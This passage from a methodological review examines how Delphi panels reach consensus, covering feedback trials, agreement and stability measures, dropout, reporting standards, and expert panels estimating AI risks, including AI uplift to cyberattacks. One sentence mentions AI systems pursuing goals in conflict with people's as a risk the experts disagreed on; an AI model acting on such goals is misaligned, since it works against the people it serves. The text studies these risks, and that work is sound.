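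The feedback may also have changed the lists. Colorectal patients in the two arms made different decisions on 10 of 46 items, and oesophageal professionals on 7 of 36. In the other four comparisons, the arms differed on only one to three items. One of the colorectal items was passing blood, which patients rated 7 on average in round one and professionals rated 5. In round two, 79% of the patients who saw only other patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' ratings. The threshold for keeping an item was 70%, so only the first group kept it, apparently because of the difference in feedback.

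Other differences are harder to explain. Professionals had given the number of lymph nodes removed a higher rating than patients had, yet patients who saw the professionals' rating were less likely to call the item essential than those who didn't (56% against 74%). With just over 40 patients in each arm and 46 items to compare, a few such gaps will arise by chance. Across all three panels, Brookes and colleagues compared round-two ratings 240 times and found 21 differences at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 12.

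They also describe a 1999 trial in which doctors and health care managers rated measures of quality in primary care after seeing either their own group's ratings or the whole panel's. The arms again differed on which measures they considered valid. A facilitator may therefore influence the final list by choosing whose ratings to show, even if every figure is accurate.

It is harder to say which list is better. Patients who lowered their rating for passing blood may have inferred that surgeons had a good reason to worry about it less, or they may have just deferred to them. Patients are on the panel because they know what living with the condition is like, so when they adopt the professionals' ratings, the panel may gain agreement but lose that information. Reporting each group's first-round ratings alongside the final list would at least preserve it.

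### When a panel already agrees

*A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, 2017) added a third arm. Its panel rated 79 outcomes for early prostate cancer, and 109 patients and 49 professionals completed both rounds. Participants in one arm saw their own group's ratings, those in another saw both groups' ratings separately, and those in the third saw all the ratings combined.

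Combined feedback can hide a disagreement. This panel had 118 patients and 56 professionals in round one. If the patients rated an outcome 8 on average and the professionals rated it 5, the combined average would be about 7. That would look like general support, but it would mostly be a result of how many patients the facilitator recruited.

The type of feedback made little difference in this trial. Before any feedback, patients and professionals already agreed on 91% of outcomes in the own-group arm, 90% in the separate arm and 84% in the combined arm. Afterwards they agreed on 92%, 90% and either 84% (according to the paper's abstract) or 87% (according to its main text). The spread of ratings fell slightly more with own-group feedback than with combined feedback, but MacLennan and colleagues did not consider the difference meaningful.

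They suggest that high initial agreement explains the result. This is plausible because, if patients and professionals give similar ratings, every arm receives nearly the same feedback. The two cancer panels in Brookes's trials started with only 67% agreement. But the breast reconstruction panel started at 91%, on a more lenient threshold, and its arms still ended up four items apart.

MacLennan and colleagues' results for the spread of ratings are barely consistent with Brookes's, although they describe them as consistent. The upper limit of their 95% confidence interval was a reduction in standard deviation only 0.035 points greater with separate feedback than with own-group feedback. Brookes's estimates of this difference were 0.08 for breast reconstruction and 0.18 and 0.26 for the cancer panels, and only the interval for breast reconstruction overlaps with MacLennan's. The effect probably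 varies between panels, but the true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show because both teams treated each item as a separate observation even though the same people had rated them all.

None of these trials had an arm with no feedback, so they can't show how much panelists would have changed their minds anyway. MacLennan and colleagues asked panelists why they had changed their scores. Of the 110 who gave reasons, 51% mentioned having time to reflect and 33% mentioned other people's scores. Such answers are weak evidence about anchoring, since people may not notice when a number has influenced them. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change*, based on reasons panelists gave in three cancer studies, suggests that the two explanations overlap. Seeing other people's scores prompted some panelists to think about an outcome from someone else's point of view.

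### Rationales and reminders

A facilitator can send back rationales as well as ratings. In *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave one arm of a working panel summary statistics and rationales, and the other rationales alone. The panel was ranking research topics in landscape architecture, according to Meijering's doctoral thesis on the method, *Probing the Power of Apollo* (2016).

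The experts changed their opinions to a similar degree in both arms. In one of the questionnaire's two sections, though, agreement changed differently between the arms, mainly because it fell among the experts who saw only rationales. One might expect this if a median draws everyone toward the same value while arguments move people in different directions. Whether the fall was bad depends on the arguments, since an expert who reads a good case against a popular topic ought to disagree with the majority more than before.

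When asked in round three, the experts said they wanted both kinds of feedback and tended to find the rationales somewhat more useful. The trial tested the effect of adding statistics to rationales. Without a statistics-only arm, it could not test the effect of adding rationales to statistics, which is the more common decision. Brookes and colleagues wrote that they knew of no research on this, although Dalkey had tested it with students and found no gain in accuracy.

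A second trial, Meijering and Tobi's *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018), varied whether experts saw their own first ratings next to the group's. The panel was choosing the most relevant components of urban sustainability. Experts who didn't see their earlier ratings changed them more often and seemed to move further toward the group, but agreement among them increased no more than among those who did.

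Some of those changes may have come from forgetting. An expert who has forgotten giving a 6 and now gives a 7 counts as having revised, and such slips would change ratings without increasing agreement. Reminding experts of their earlier ratings lets the facilitator distinguish revision from forgetting, but it may encourage them to keep those ratings.

### Pointing out the favourites

Delphi panelists can rate every item as critical, and in health studies they often come close, which defeats the purpose of a short list. *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* (Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that addressed this problem. Surgeons, dietitians and other professionals rated 97 items, in four sections, to choose what an international registry of obesity surgery should record. In round two, everyone saw median ratings, and one arm also saw the five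 most popular items in each section, which the researchers hoped would help panelists concentrate on the essentials.

The number of items above the 70% threshold rose by a similar amount in both arms between rounds one and two, from 58 to 70 with the usual feedback and from 53 to 66 in the arm that saw the favourites. Support for the favourites rose little in either arm, partly because more than 90% of panelists already supported many of them.

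Chalmers and colleagues suggest that panelists tried so hard to reach consensus that they lost sight of the need to choose. The 70% threshold may also have contributed. An item can have a median of 7 when only half the panel rates it 7 or higher. If some of the others then move up to the median, the item can pass the threshold without changing the median. Convergence therefore tends to lengthen the list when a panel rates most things highly. A later meeting made most of the cuts, leaving a core set of only 12 items.

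The first round of this trial also helps in judging Brookes's results. Before the researchers treated the two arms differently, the arms disagreed about 11 of the 97 items (11%). Brookes's arms disagreed about 3% to 22% of items after different feedback, so only the two largest differences, for the colorectal patients and the oesophageal professionals, stand out from what chance might produce in groups of roughly this size.

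In round two, the arms of Chalmers's trial disagreed about only four items. Both arms had seen medians from the same first round, which would have drawn them toward the same answers, so the result doesn't show that two separate panels would have reached the same list.

### When panelists leave

Random assignment makes the arms comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if more people leave one arm than another. Brookes and colleagues cite earlier evidence that panellists with minority opinions are more likely to drop out.

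Suppose each arm has 100 panelists, 65 of whom consider an item critical, and nobody changes their mind. If nobody drops out of the first arm, the item has 65% support and misses a 70% threshold. If 10 of the 65 supporters and 15 of the 35 others drop out of the second arm, support rises to 55 out of 75, or 73%, and the item passes. The two arms then produce different lists even though the feedback changed no one's opinion.

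This is a serious concern for Meijering and Tobi's trial of rationales, because more experts dropped out of the arm that saw statistics. If those who left disagreed with the majority, their departure would have helped keep agreement higher in that arm.

Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) found the largest difference in dropout, in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*. They assigned 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to either a three-round Delphi or a real-time one, to choose outcomes for trials in newborn babies with disturbed brain function. Panelists in the real-time version rated each outcome before seeing anyone else's ratings, which avoided the usual weakness of real-time Delphis. 83% of them finished, compared with 54% of panelists in the three-round version.

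The real-time arm approved 65 of the 92 outcomes and the three-round arm approved 50. The arms classified 25 outcomes differently according to the detailed results, or 26 according to the abstract. In each case one arm had left the outcome undecided, so neither arm approved an outcome that the other had rejected.

The convergence figures do not clearly support Quirke and colleagues' conclusion that the real-time format produced better convergence as well as less dropout. Across all ratings, the standard deviation fell from 1.92 to 1.87 in the real-time arm and from 2.17 to 2.08 in the three-round arm, a slightly larger fall. The real-time arm looks better only when the analysis includes just the ratings that panelists changed, and most panelists never changed theirs. The initial spreads also differed, so the two sets of ratings were not well matched before feedback.

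Similar dropout in each arm is reassuring but not conclusive, since different kinds of people may have left. In Chalmers's trial, more than half of the panelists did not return for round two, at about the same rate in both arms. The researchers compared the first and second ratings of only those who returned, so dropout cannot explain why the lists grew. MacLennan and colleagues lost few panelists, and those who left had given average ratings close to everyone else's. Similar averages do not rule out a problem, because people with unusually high and unusually low opinions could both leave and their ratings could balance out.

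A stricter check would recalculate the final list, including the last rating of everyone who dropped out. If the arms still choose different items, dropout after the first rating is unlikely to fully explain the difference. Quirke's three-round arm ended with only 27 parents, 26 health professionals and 7 researchers. Its rules allowed the panel to exclude an outcome only if no more than half of each group rated it critical, so four of the seven researchers could keep an outcome under consideration by rating it critical.

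## What the records of working panels show about consensus

Few Delphi studies include a randomised comparison. Most run a single panel and report how many items reached consensus, often with little else about how closely the panelists agreed. That number depends on how the facilitators measured agreement, where they set the threshold and who was still answering in the last round.

### Measuring agreement

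The most common measure of consensus is percentage agreement, the share of panelists whose answers fall in a chosen part of the scale. The interquartile range instead measures how widely the answers are spread, wherever on the scale they fall. If panelists rate an item from 1 to 9, where 9 means critical, a study might define consensus as at least 70% of them giving a rating of 7 or higher, or as an interquartile range of no more than 2.

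| Item | Ratings | Share rating it 7 or higher | Interquartile range | 70% rule | Range rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 70% | 6 | Consensus | No consensus |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 30% | 1 | No consensus | Consensus |

Item A passes the 70% rule even though three panelists think it hardly matters. Its mean rating is 6, a score that no panelist gave. The panelists agree closely about item B, but it fails the rule because most of them rated it one point below the cut-off. Percentage agreement is useful for choosing a shortlist of items with enough support, but it is a poor guide to whether the experts hold the same view.

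The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is useful for comparing estimates in different units, such as years and dollars, but can mislead on a rating scale. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 have a coefficient of 0.10. If the facilitator reversed the scale so that 1 meant critical, the same three opinions would become 3, 2 and 1, and the coefficient would rise to 0.41.

When panelists rank items instead of rating them, facilitators can use Kendall's *W*. They add up the ranks each item received and measure how far apart the totals are. If *m* panelists rank *n* items, and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their mean, then

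*W* = 12*S* / [*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)]

Suppose two panelists rank three items 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3. The totals are 4, 5 and 9, their mean is 6, *S* is 14 and *W* is 0.78. Identical rankings give a *W* of 1. Two equal camps with opposite rankings give 0, even though the members of each camp agree completely. A high *W* doesn't mean anyone thinks the items are important, since panelists can put ten trivial items in the same order.

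Some measures of consensus partly reflect how flexible the experts' opinions are. *Sample records for delphi expert consensus*, a collection of abstracts, includes a comparison of nine such measures. Seven depended considerably on this flexibility. The interquartile range depended on it much less but was the measure most affected by the number of experts.

### Measuring stability

Panelists who agree in one round may not agree in the next. Some researchers have checked for stability by applying a chi-squared test to the answers from two rounds. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, object that the test doesn't show whether responses are stable. If four panelists switch from yes to no and four others switch from no to yes, the group totals stay the same, so comparing totals can miss a great deal of change.

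Holey and colleagues used kappa instead, which compares each panelist's own answers in two rounds and allows for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 80% of answers match and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. The study used a weighted version, which treats a move from second place to third as a smaller change than a move from second to eighth.

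Holey and colleagues asked 12 students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy to rate eight statements about teamwork and rank them by importance over three rounds. Kappa for the rankings was between 0.31 and 0.70 from the first round to the second, and between 0.49 and 0.84 from the second to the third. They saw a trend toward stability, but kappa rose for five statements and fell for three, which is weak evidence from so small a panel. The group ranked the same statement first in every round, even though that statement had the lowest kappa between the first two rounds, so a group's ranking can evidently stay the same while its members change theirs.

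The facilitators also reworded some statements between rounds to move toward consensus. This makes the rise in agreement harder to interpret, because students may have accepted the new wording without changing their opinion of the old one.

### What published studies report

Many studies that claim consensus don't say what they mean by it. In *Defining consensus* (2014), Diamond, Grant and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of the 98 that set out to assess consensus, 72 defined it and 64 did so in advance. The most common definition was percentage agreement, with a median threshold of 75%.

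Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, summarised 12 reviews covering 883 studies. In the reviews that checked, 74% to 83% of studies defined consensus. In one review, the level of agreement required ranged from 20% to 100%, although most studies required at least 60%. At a 60% threshold, up to 40% of the experts may reject the view reported as the panel's consensus. Niederberger and Spranger note that readers don't learn who these experts are or what they think.

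Most of these studies had two or three rounds, but one review found a range from 0 to 14. In four reviews, between 38% and 55% of studies did not describe how they designed the feedback. In one of the four, 9% of studies gave panelists no feedback, so they barely qualified as Delphi studies. Few studies specified stability. A review of health care studies found one that did, and a review of palliative care studies found two.

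In a later review, *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) analysed 287 studies published between January 2018 and April 2021. Three rounds were most common (54%), followed by two (36%), and the longest study had eight. Percentage agreement was again the usual measure of consensus, used in 81% of studies. The most common thresholds were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49), but thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%.

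Even studies with the same threshold may not be comparable. Some counted only the top point of the scale as agreement, others counted two or more points, and 12% left this unclear. Lange and colleagues, cited by Schifano and Niederberger, compared scales with three, five and nine points. With a 75% threshold, panelists reached consensus least often on the five-point scale and most often on the nine-point one, but a different number of points counted as agreement on each scale.

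In 43% of the studies, the researchers said they had used a modified Delphi. Some called their study modified because the participants met, and others because they didn't.

Missing information makes many of the results hard to assess:

- 61% of studies didn't say when the researchers had defined consensus.
- 62% didn't say how the researchers had analysed panelists' written comments.
- 46% didn't make clear why the rounds had ended.

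Only 9% gave stable judgments as a reason for stopping. These figures probably make the field look better than it is, because Schifano and Niederberger left out studies that didn't explain how they determined consensus or didn't clearly have the basic features of a Delphi. For these reasons, they excluded 194 of the 490 studies that remained after earlier checks.

### How a record can overstate agreement

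Dropout raised percentage agreement in Holey's panel for one round. In the first round, seven of the 12 students (58%) agreed with one of the statements. Two students missed the second round, and seven of the remaining ten (70%) agreed. Both returned for the third round and disagreed, so agreement fell back to 58%. The number who agreed was the same in every round, but a facilitator who used a 70% threshold and stopped after the second round would have reported consensus.

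Holey and colleagues could detect this only because the two students came back. Many studies invite only those who answered the previous round, so anyone who misses a round is excluded from the rest. In Schifano and Niederberger's review, the average panel shrank from about 60 people in the first round to 47 in the last. They cite an experiment by Boel and colleagues in which 61% of panelists responded when the researchers invited everyone to every round, compared with 46% when they invited only previous respondents.

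Facilitators can also choose a threshold after seeing the answers. Suppose support for ten items is 62%, 66%, 68%, 71%, 72%, 74%, 76%, 79%, 81% and 88%. A threshold of 70% gives consensus on seven items, 75% on four and 80% on two. All three thresholds are common, so none would look odd to a reader. Researchers reported defining consensus after the round in only 3% of the 287 studies, and in advance in 36%. In many of the other 61%, they may have set a threshold beforehand without mentioning it, but readers can't tell.

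A less obvious problem arises when facilitators remove an item as soon as it reaches the threshold. This saves panelists time, and it may be one reason the 287 studies went from a median of 45 rating items in the first round to a median of 24 items of all kinds in the last. But it also favors acceptance, because only the items that fail are rated again. Suppose an item has support close to the threshold and a 50% chance of passing in any round. If the facilitator accepts it the first time it passes, it has an 87.5% chance of acceptance within three rounds. If it has to pass two rounds in a row, the chance is 37.5%. The gap would be smaller in a real panel, because the calculation treats the rounds as independent and most people repeat many of their answers.

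Items that reach the agreement threshold in one round can fall below it when panelists vote again. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, used a Delphi panel to help decide what reports of consensus studies should include. An item needed at least 80% agreement in two rounds. One item, on the involvement of patients and the public, received 87.5% in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third. If the facilitators had not put it to another vote after the first round, they would have recorded a consensus. Four items reached the threshold in the first round and fell below it in the second.

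Gattrell and colleagues openly report that the project's steering committee, whose members had not voted in the panel, unanimously restored the item about patients to the checklist because they considered patient involvement essential in many studies. The committee may well have been right, but the item's inclusion reflects its judgment, not the panel's consensus.

### What reporting standards ask for

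The resulting checklist, ACCORD, has 35 items and applies to any consensus method in biomedical research. Several address the problems above. Authors should define consensus and explain why they chose that definition, say whether items that reached consensus stayed in later votes, and list every item they changed or removed and say when and why. They should also report the number of panelists and the response rate at each step, any departures from the protocol, and any part the steering committee played in the panel's decisions.

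Under DELPHISTAR, a standard for Delphi studies in the health and social sciences, authors should identify the study as a Delphi in its title, justify the choice of method, state its aim and give information about the protocol. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* describes how the standard's developers surveyed people who had run or studied Delphis. Their emails reached 934 people, of whom 91, 69 and 56 completed the three rounds. When at least 75% of respondents gave an item one of the top two ratings on a seven-point scale, the developers accepted it and removed it from later rounds. One item, on describing the research team, passed in the first round with the support of 69 of the 91 respondents, and one vote fewer would have sent it to a second round.

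These standards would make many Delphi studies easier to judge. However, ACCORD's items cover the final outcome and participation at each step, and none requires authors to publish the ratings from every round, the number of panelists who changed them, or the last answers of panelists who left. A study could therefore follow the whole checklist and still not show whether the panel converged. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* (2025) considers both standards too new for anyone to know how widely researchers will adopt them.

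### Who changes their answers

Most published records give only totals, so they show little about which panelists changed their answers. Suppose a panel of 20 splits 12 to 8 in favour of an item in one round and 15 to 5 in the next. As few as three panelists may have changed their answers, or as many as 13 if all eight opponents and five of the supporters switched sides.

Schifano and Niederberger describe a study by Barrios and colleagues that followed individual panelists. Panelists were more likely to move toward the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. When it showed less, some seemed to move away from the group's view deliberately. Barrios and colleagues suspected that these panelists were trying to influence the result once they knew how close it was. If so, telling panelists the level of agreement can encourage strategic voting as well as conformity. Schifano and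 Niederberger knew of no other published study of this effect, so the study needs repeating.

Schifano and Niederberger also report a hypothesis by Fish and colleagues that patients take up feedback from other groups less often than health professionals do, and say that another study had similar findings. If this is right, patients' first ratings will have a disproportionately large effect on the final result in panels that combine the two groups.

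Panelists may also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Schifano and Niederberger suggest that some may agree with the majority to help bring the study to an end. They describe this as a form of satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer without working to find the best one. Few panelists would admit to this, but many say they answer intuitively. In the first round of the DELPHISTAR study, whose respondents had experience running Delphis, only 34% said they had considered their answers carefully throughout, while 51% said they had sometimes answered intuitively and 12% said they had generally done so.

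### A large panel on the risks of AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a much larger study than most in the health reviews. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of risk from AI, including cyberattacks, job losses and false information. The experts rated how vulnerable different groups and industries were to each risk and how responsible different groups were for dealing with it. They also estimated how severe the harm would be over the next five years.

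The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings, each other's comments, and summaries of those comments. AI wrote at least some of the summaries, but panelists could check them against the original comments, a safeguard most Delphi panels lack.

Some experts clearly read other panelists' comments and argued with them. One dismissed the claim that bias comes from developers' choices about data and training, and said users should bear more of the responsibility, as people who commit crimes with knives do. Such replies are good evidence that the panel exchanged reasons, but they don't show whether anyone changed a rating because of them.

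The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They agreed, for example, that AI users were extremely vulnerable to the concentration of power.

How impressive this contrast is depends on the rule for consensus, which Saeri and colleagues state in more than one way. In their methods section, consensus requires at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The second figure is more than 50% in a supplementary file, and the chart captions include only the 90% requirement. Suppose 100 experts rate a group's vulnerability, and 7 choose 2, 18 choose 3, 55 choose 4 and 20 choose 5. The median is 4, 93% of ratings are within one point of it, and 55% are exactly on it. This would count as consensus under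 the supplement's rule but not under the one in the methods section.

The two-part rule also favours the end of the scale. If the median on a five-point scale is 5, at least half the ratings must be 5, which almost meets the requirement for more than 50%. If the median is 3, only 30% of the ratings might be 3, with the rest split above and below it. Part of the gap between 81% and 14% could therefore come from the rule. If Saeri and colleagues applied only the 90% requirement, the rule would tend to favour the middle, because three ratings (2, 3 and 4) are within one point of 3 but only two (4 and 5) are within one point of 5. The gap would then be stronger evidence that the experts agreed more about extreme vulnerability.

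The published results also don't show how much the Delphi process contributed to this agreement. None of the 14 supplementary files is about changes between rounds, so the experts may have agreed just as closely in September as in November. The questionnaires in later rounds contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but meant that an expert who did nothing kept the same rating. Stable answers in such a study could reflect firm opinions or a reluctance to go through a long questionnaire again. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers may be able to investigate this.

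Saeri and colleagues report that the experts remained far apart on the probability of catastrophic harm, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers averaged these distributions and did not apply a consensus threshold.

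An average can hide disagreement among experts. The panel's mean probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, assuming no further measures against AI risks, was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's mean, not the range of the experts' opinions. A panel's mean would be 20% if everyone said 20%, but also if half said zero and half said 40%.

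The experts also did not agree on priorities. When asked to choose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one.

The study's panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if no further measures were taken. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to society, so a risk could meet this definition without causing mass death. With practical, cost-effective measures in place, five risks remained above 10%. One of the five was environmental harm, which only 34 of the experts rated, because panelists assessed severity only in areas they said they knew.

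Saeri and colleagues describe these probabilities as a summary of what the experts believe, not as measured frequencies. They chose people for their knowledge of AI risks, not for their record in forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. The estimates cover the period until 2030, so nobody can yet check most of them against what happens. Even then, they will be hard to score, because experts who estimated the probability of the same risk may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

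Saeri and colleagues note that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is a loose test, since 2% and 20% would count as consistent. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a much worse outcome, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million.

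## Whether separate panels reach the same answer

Saeri and colleagues published far more about their panel of 272 experts than most Delphi researchers do, but they ran only one panel, so nobody knows how close its estimates would have been to those of another panel of the same size.

Comparing separate panels is a stricter test of reduced variability than watching one panel converge. A single panel can converge simply because its members move toward the number they are shown. Separate panels don't see each other's answers, so they will end up close together only if their members share knowledge or mistakes.

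### Ways to compare panels

Researchers can give the same questions to two separately recruited panels that have no contact with each other. If different teams also choose the experts and write the feedback, the gap between the final answers includes the effect of those choices. A client wants to know whether another institution would have given different advice, and this second design comes closest to testing that.

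Recruiting one pool of experts and splitting it, preferably at random, is cheaper than recruiting each panel separately. Comparing the two halves' results shows how much the answer depends on who was in each group and what they told each other. It can't reveal a biased invitation list, because both halves come from the same list.

Researchers can also question the same panel again after some months, when the feedback is no longer in front of it. This could reveal the temporary conformity that worried Scheibe and colleagues. But panelists may remember their old answers, or later events may give them good reason to change them. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a study that asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. They already knew what had happened since, so their new answers can't show how stable the original ones were.

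Whichever design they use, researchers need each panel's answers from both before and after the feedback. A final gap of 20 points between two panels' medians means the process narrowed the gap if it started at 40 points, but widened it if it started at 10.

### Dalkey's reliability curve

Dalkey found that larger groups agree better with each other by assembling random pairs of groups from his students' recorded answers. For each pair, he correlated the two groups' medians on 20 questions, then averaged the correlations for each group size. The average rose steadily with group size. Dalkey could not explain why the rise was nearly linear between 3 and 11 members.

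A standard formula from test theory suggests an explanation. If the answers of two individuals have a correlation of *r* across a set of questions, and people err independently, the correlation between the means of two groups of *n* people is

*nr* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

When *r* is 0.1, this gives 0.25 for groups of 3, 0.44 for groups of 7 and 0.55 for groups of 11. A straight line from the first value to the last would pass through 0.40 at 7, so the curve is nearly straight. Dalkey used medians, which behave a little differently, but a nearly straight line is roughly what one would expect if individual students agreed only weakly.

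The members of these groups had never exchanged feedback as a group, so the curve shows the benefit of pooling more people's answers, not of the Delphi procedure. A correlation also doesn't measure how close the two groups' answers are. If one group's medians were always double the other's, the correlation would be 1, yet a client with a single question would get very different numbers from the two groups.

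*Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* reports a modern test of the same kind. The researchers drew random subsamples from three completed surveys and counted how many items had the same median in the subsample as in the full survey. With 60 people, the medians matched on 81% of items on average, but one survey needed subsamples of 80 people to reach 80%. Many Delphi panels are smaller than that, and the method overstates how well separate panels would agree, because the researchers compared each subsample with the survey it came from. However, medians that don't match may differ by only one point.

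### Repeat panels in health care

Duffield (1993), in *The Delphi technique*, compared two real panels of registered nurses who were managers or worked in management education. Each panel judged which of 168 competencies a first-line nurse manager should have, and kept a competency if its mean rating reached 3.00 ("agree"). The panels made the same decision on 156 competencies, or 93%.

How impressive this agreement is depends on how many items each panel kept. Two panels that each kept 95% of the items at random would agree on about 90% of them, while two that each kept half at random would agree on about 50%.

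Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, allowed for agreement between panels that arises by chance. They studied the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a relative of Delphi in which doctors rate clinical scenarios alone, meet to discuss them, and then rate them again. They formed three panels of nine for hysterectomy and three for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. They chose the members by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by specialty societies. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios from 1 to 9 for the balance of risk and benefit.

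| Judgment | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary revascularisation is inappropriate | 95%, 94% and 96% | 0.52 |
| Coronary revascularisation is necessary | 93%, 92% and 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 88%, 70% and 74% | 0.51 |

The first and last rows have almost the same kappa despite very different agreement rates. An agreement rate of 95% with a kappa of 0.52 implies that each panel rated only about 55 of every 1,000 scenarios inappropriate. Any two panels would have had about 30 of those in common, so most of their agreement was on scenarios that neither rated inappropriate.

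Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The share of operations judged inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, which could mean 5% under one and 10% under another. The share judged necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the criteria might be useful for comparing populations but should not be the sole basis for an individual patient's care. This makes sense, because comparing two hospitals using one panel's criteria holds both to the same standard, while a single patient's treatment could depend on which panel wrote the criteria.

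Agreement on scenarios can also differ from agreement on patients because some scenarios are much more common than others. In *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels*, the panels rated 2,894 scenarios, but the researchers needed only 259 of them to classify the cases of 1,020 patients. Panels could therefore agree on nearly all the scenarios and still disagree on the ones doctors see most often.

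*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity*, a later review by Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012), reached the conclusion in its title. Shekelle was one of its authors. Kappas from 0.5 to 0.8 show agreement well beyond chance, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the ratings are for. The researchers also sampled the panels from the same lists in the same way, an advantage few Delphi panels have.

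### Two groups with the same evidence

Unlike the medical comparisons, a small study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, reports every expert's estimates from before and after discussion in two separate groups. The researchers asked security experts how likely criminals would be to succeed at one step of a cyberattack with help from an AI model. The experts considered five models in turn, each able to solve a harder test task than the last. All the experts began from the same baseline, a 25% chance of success without AI.

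The researchers divided the experts into two groups, putting colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five for discussion within their group, and two and a half to revise their estimate. The procedure, called IDEA (for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), is a modified Delphi that doesn't aim for consensus.

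The table gives each group's mean estimate as a percentage, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

| Task | Group A, before and after discussion | Group B, before and after discussion | Gap in points, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 30.0, 28.3 | 41.8, 27.0 | 11.8, 1.3 |
| 2 | 43.0, 41.5 | 27.4, 27.7 | 15.6, 13.8 |
| 3 | 40.0, 39.0 | 30.0, 30.0 | 10.0, 9.0 |
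| 4 | 51.7, 58.3 | 33.5, 33.0 | 18.2, 25.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | 70.0, 71.7 | 37.5, 38.0 | 32.5, 33.7 |

Whenever the members of a group disagreed at first, discussion narrowed the range of their estimates, but it did much less to narrow the gap between the groups. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who also put the questions to panels of language models, calculated that the average gap between the two human groups' estimates fell from 17.6 percentage points before discussion to 16.6 in the final estimates. Excluding the first task, the average gap grew from 19.1 to 20.5.

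On the first task, discussion brought the groups closer together. One member of group B lowered their estimate from 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's. On the fourth task, the range in group A fell from 20 percentage points to 5 and group B became unanimous, but the groups moved 7 points further apart. Most of that movement came from one member of group A, who raised their estimate from 40% to 55%. The same person might well have lowered it in group B, where the others had answered 35% and 32%.

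According to Murray and colleagues, each group had settled on its own rationale. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that isolated test problems reveal little about real operations, where many problems are tangled together. The groups had the same facts but disagreed about what they were evidence of. More discussion within either group would probably not have revealed this disagreement, since its members had come to share an assumption.

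The first estimates on later tasks were not fully independent either. Before the last task's discussion, a member of group B wrote that earlier discussion had changed how they judged the tasks. The gap may have grown partly because each group carried its reasoning from one task to the next, and partly because harder tasks left more room to disagree. These two effects are impossible to separate because the experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty.

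The sample is also very small. The researchers excluded two experts who had misread the question, and two others left early, so the last three tasks have answers from only five people, three in group A and two in group B.

 

Five people with fixed, different views can be split into groups of three and two in ten ways. In two of these, the smaller group contains either the two lowest or the two highest views, so a random split separates the views this completely 20% of the time. Chance could therefore explain why group B started lower, but it explains less well why discussion did not close the gap.

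Any pooling of the two groups also has to allow for the possibility that answers within a group are not independent. On the hardest task, the final answers were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%. The standard error of their mean is about 8 points if they are treated as five independent opinions, but about 17 if they are treated as two group answers, although an estimate from only two groups is very rough.

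Murray and colleagues recommended more detailed scenarios and more time. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a later use of IDEA that spreads the two rounds of estimates over a longer period. However, all the experts discuss their first estimates together, so there is no second group to compare them with, and we can't tell whether they have settled on one of several defensible rationales.

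### Sackman's critique and the replies

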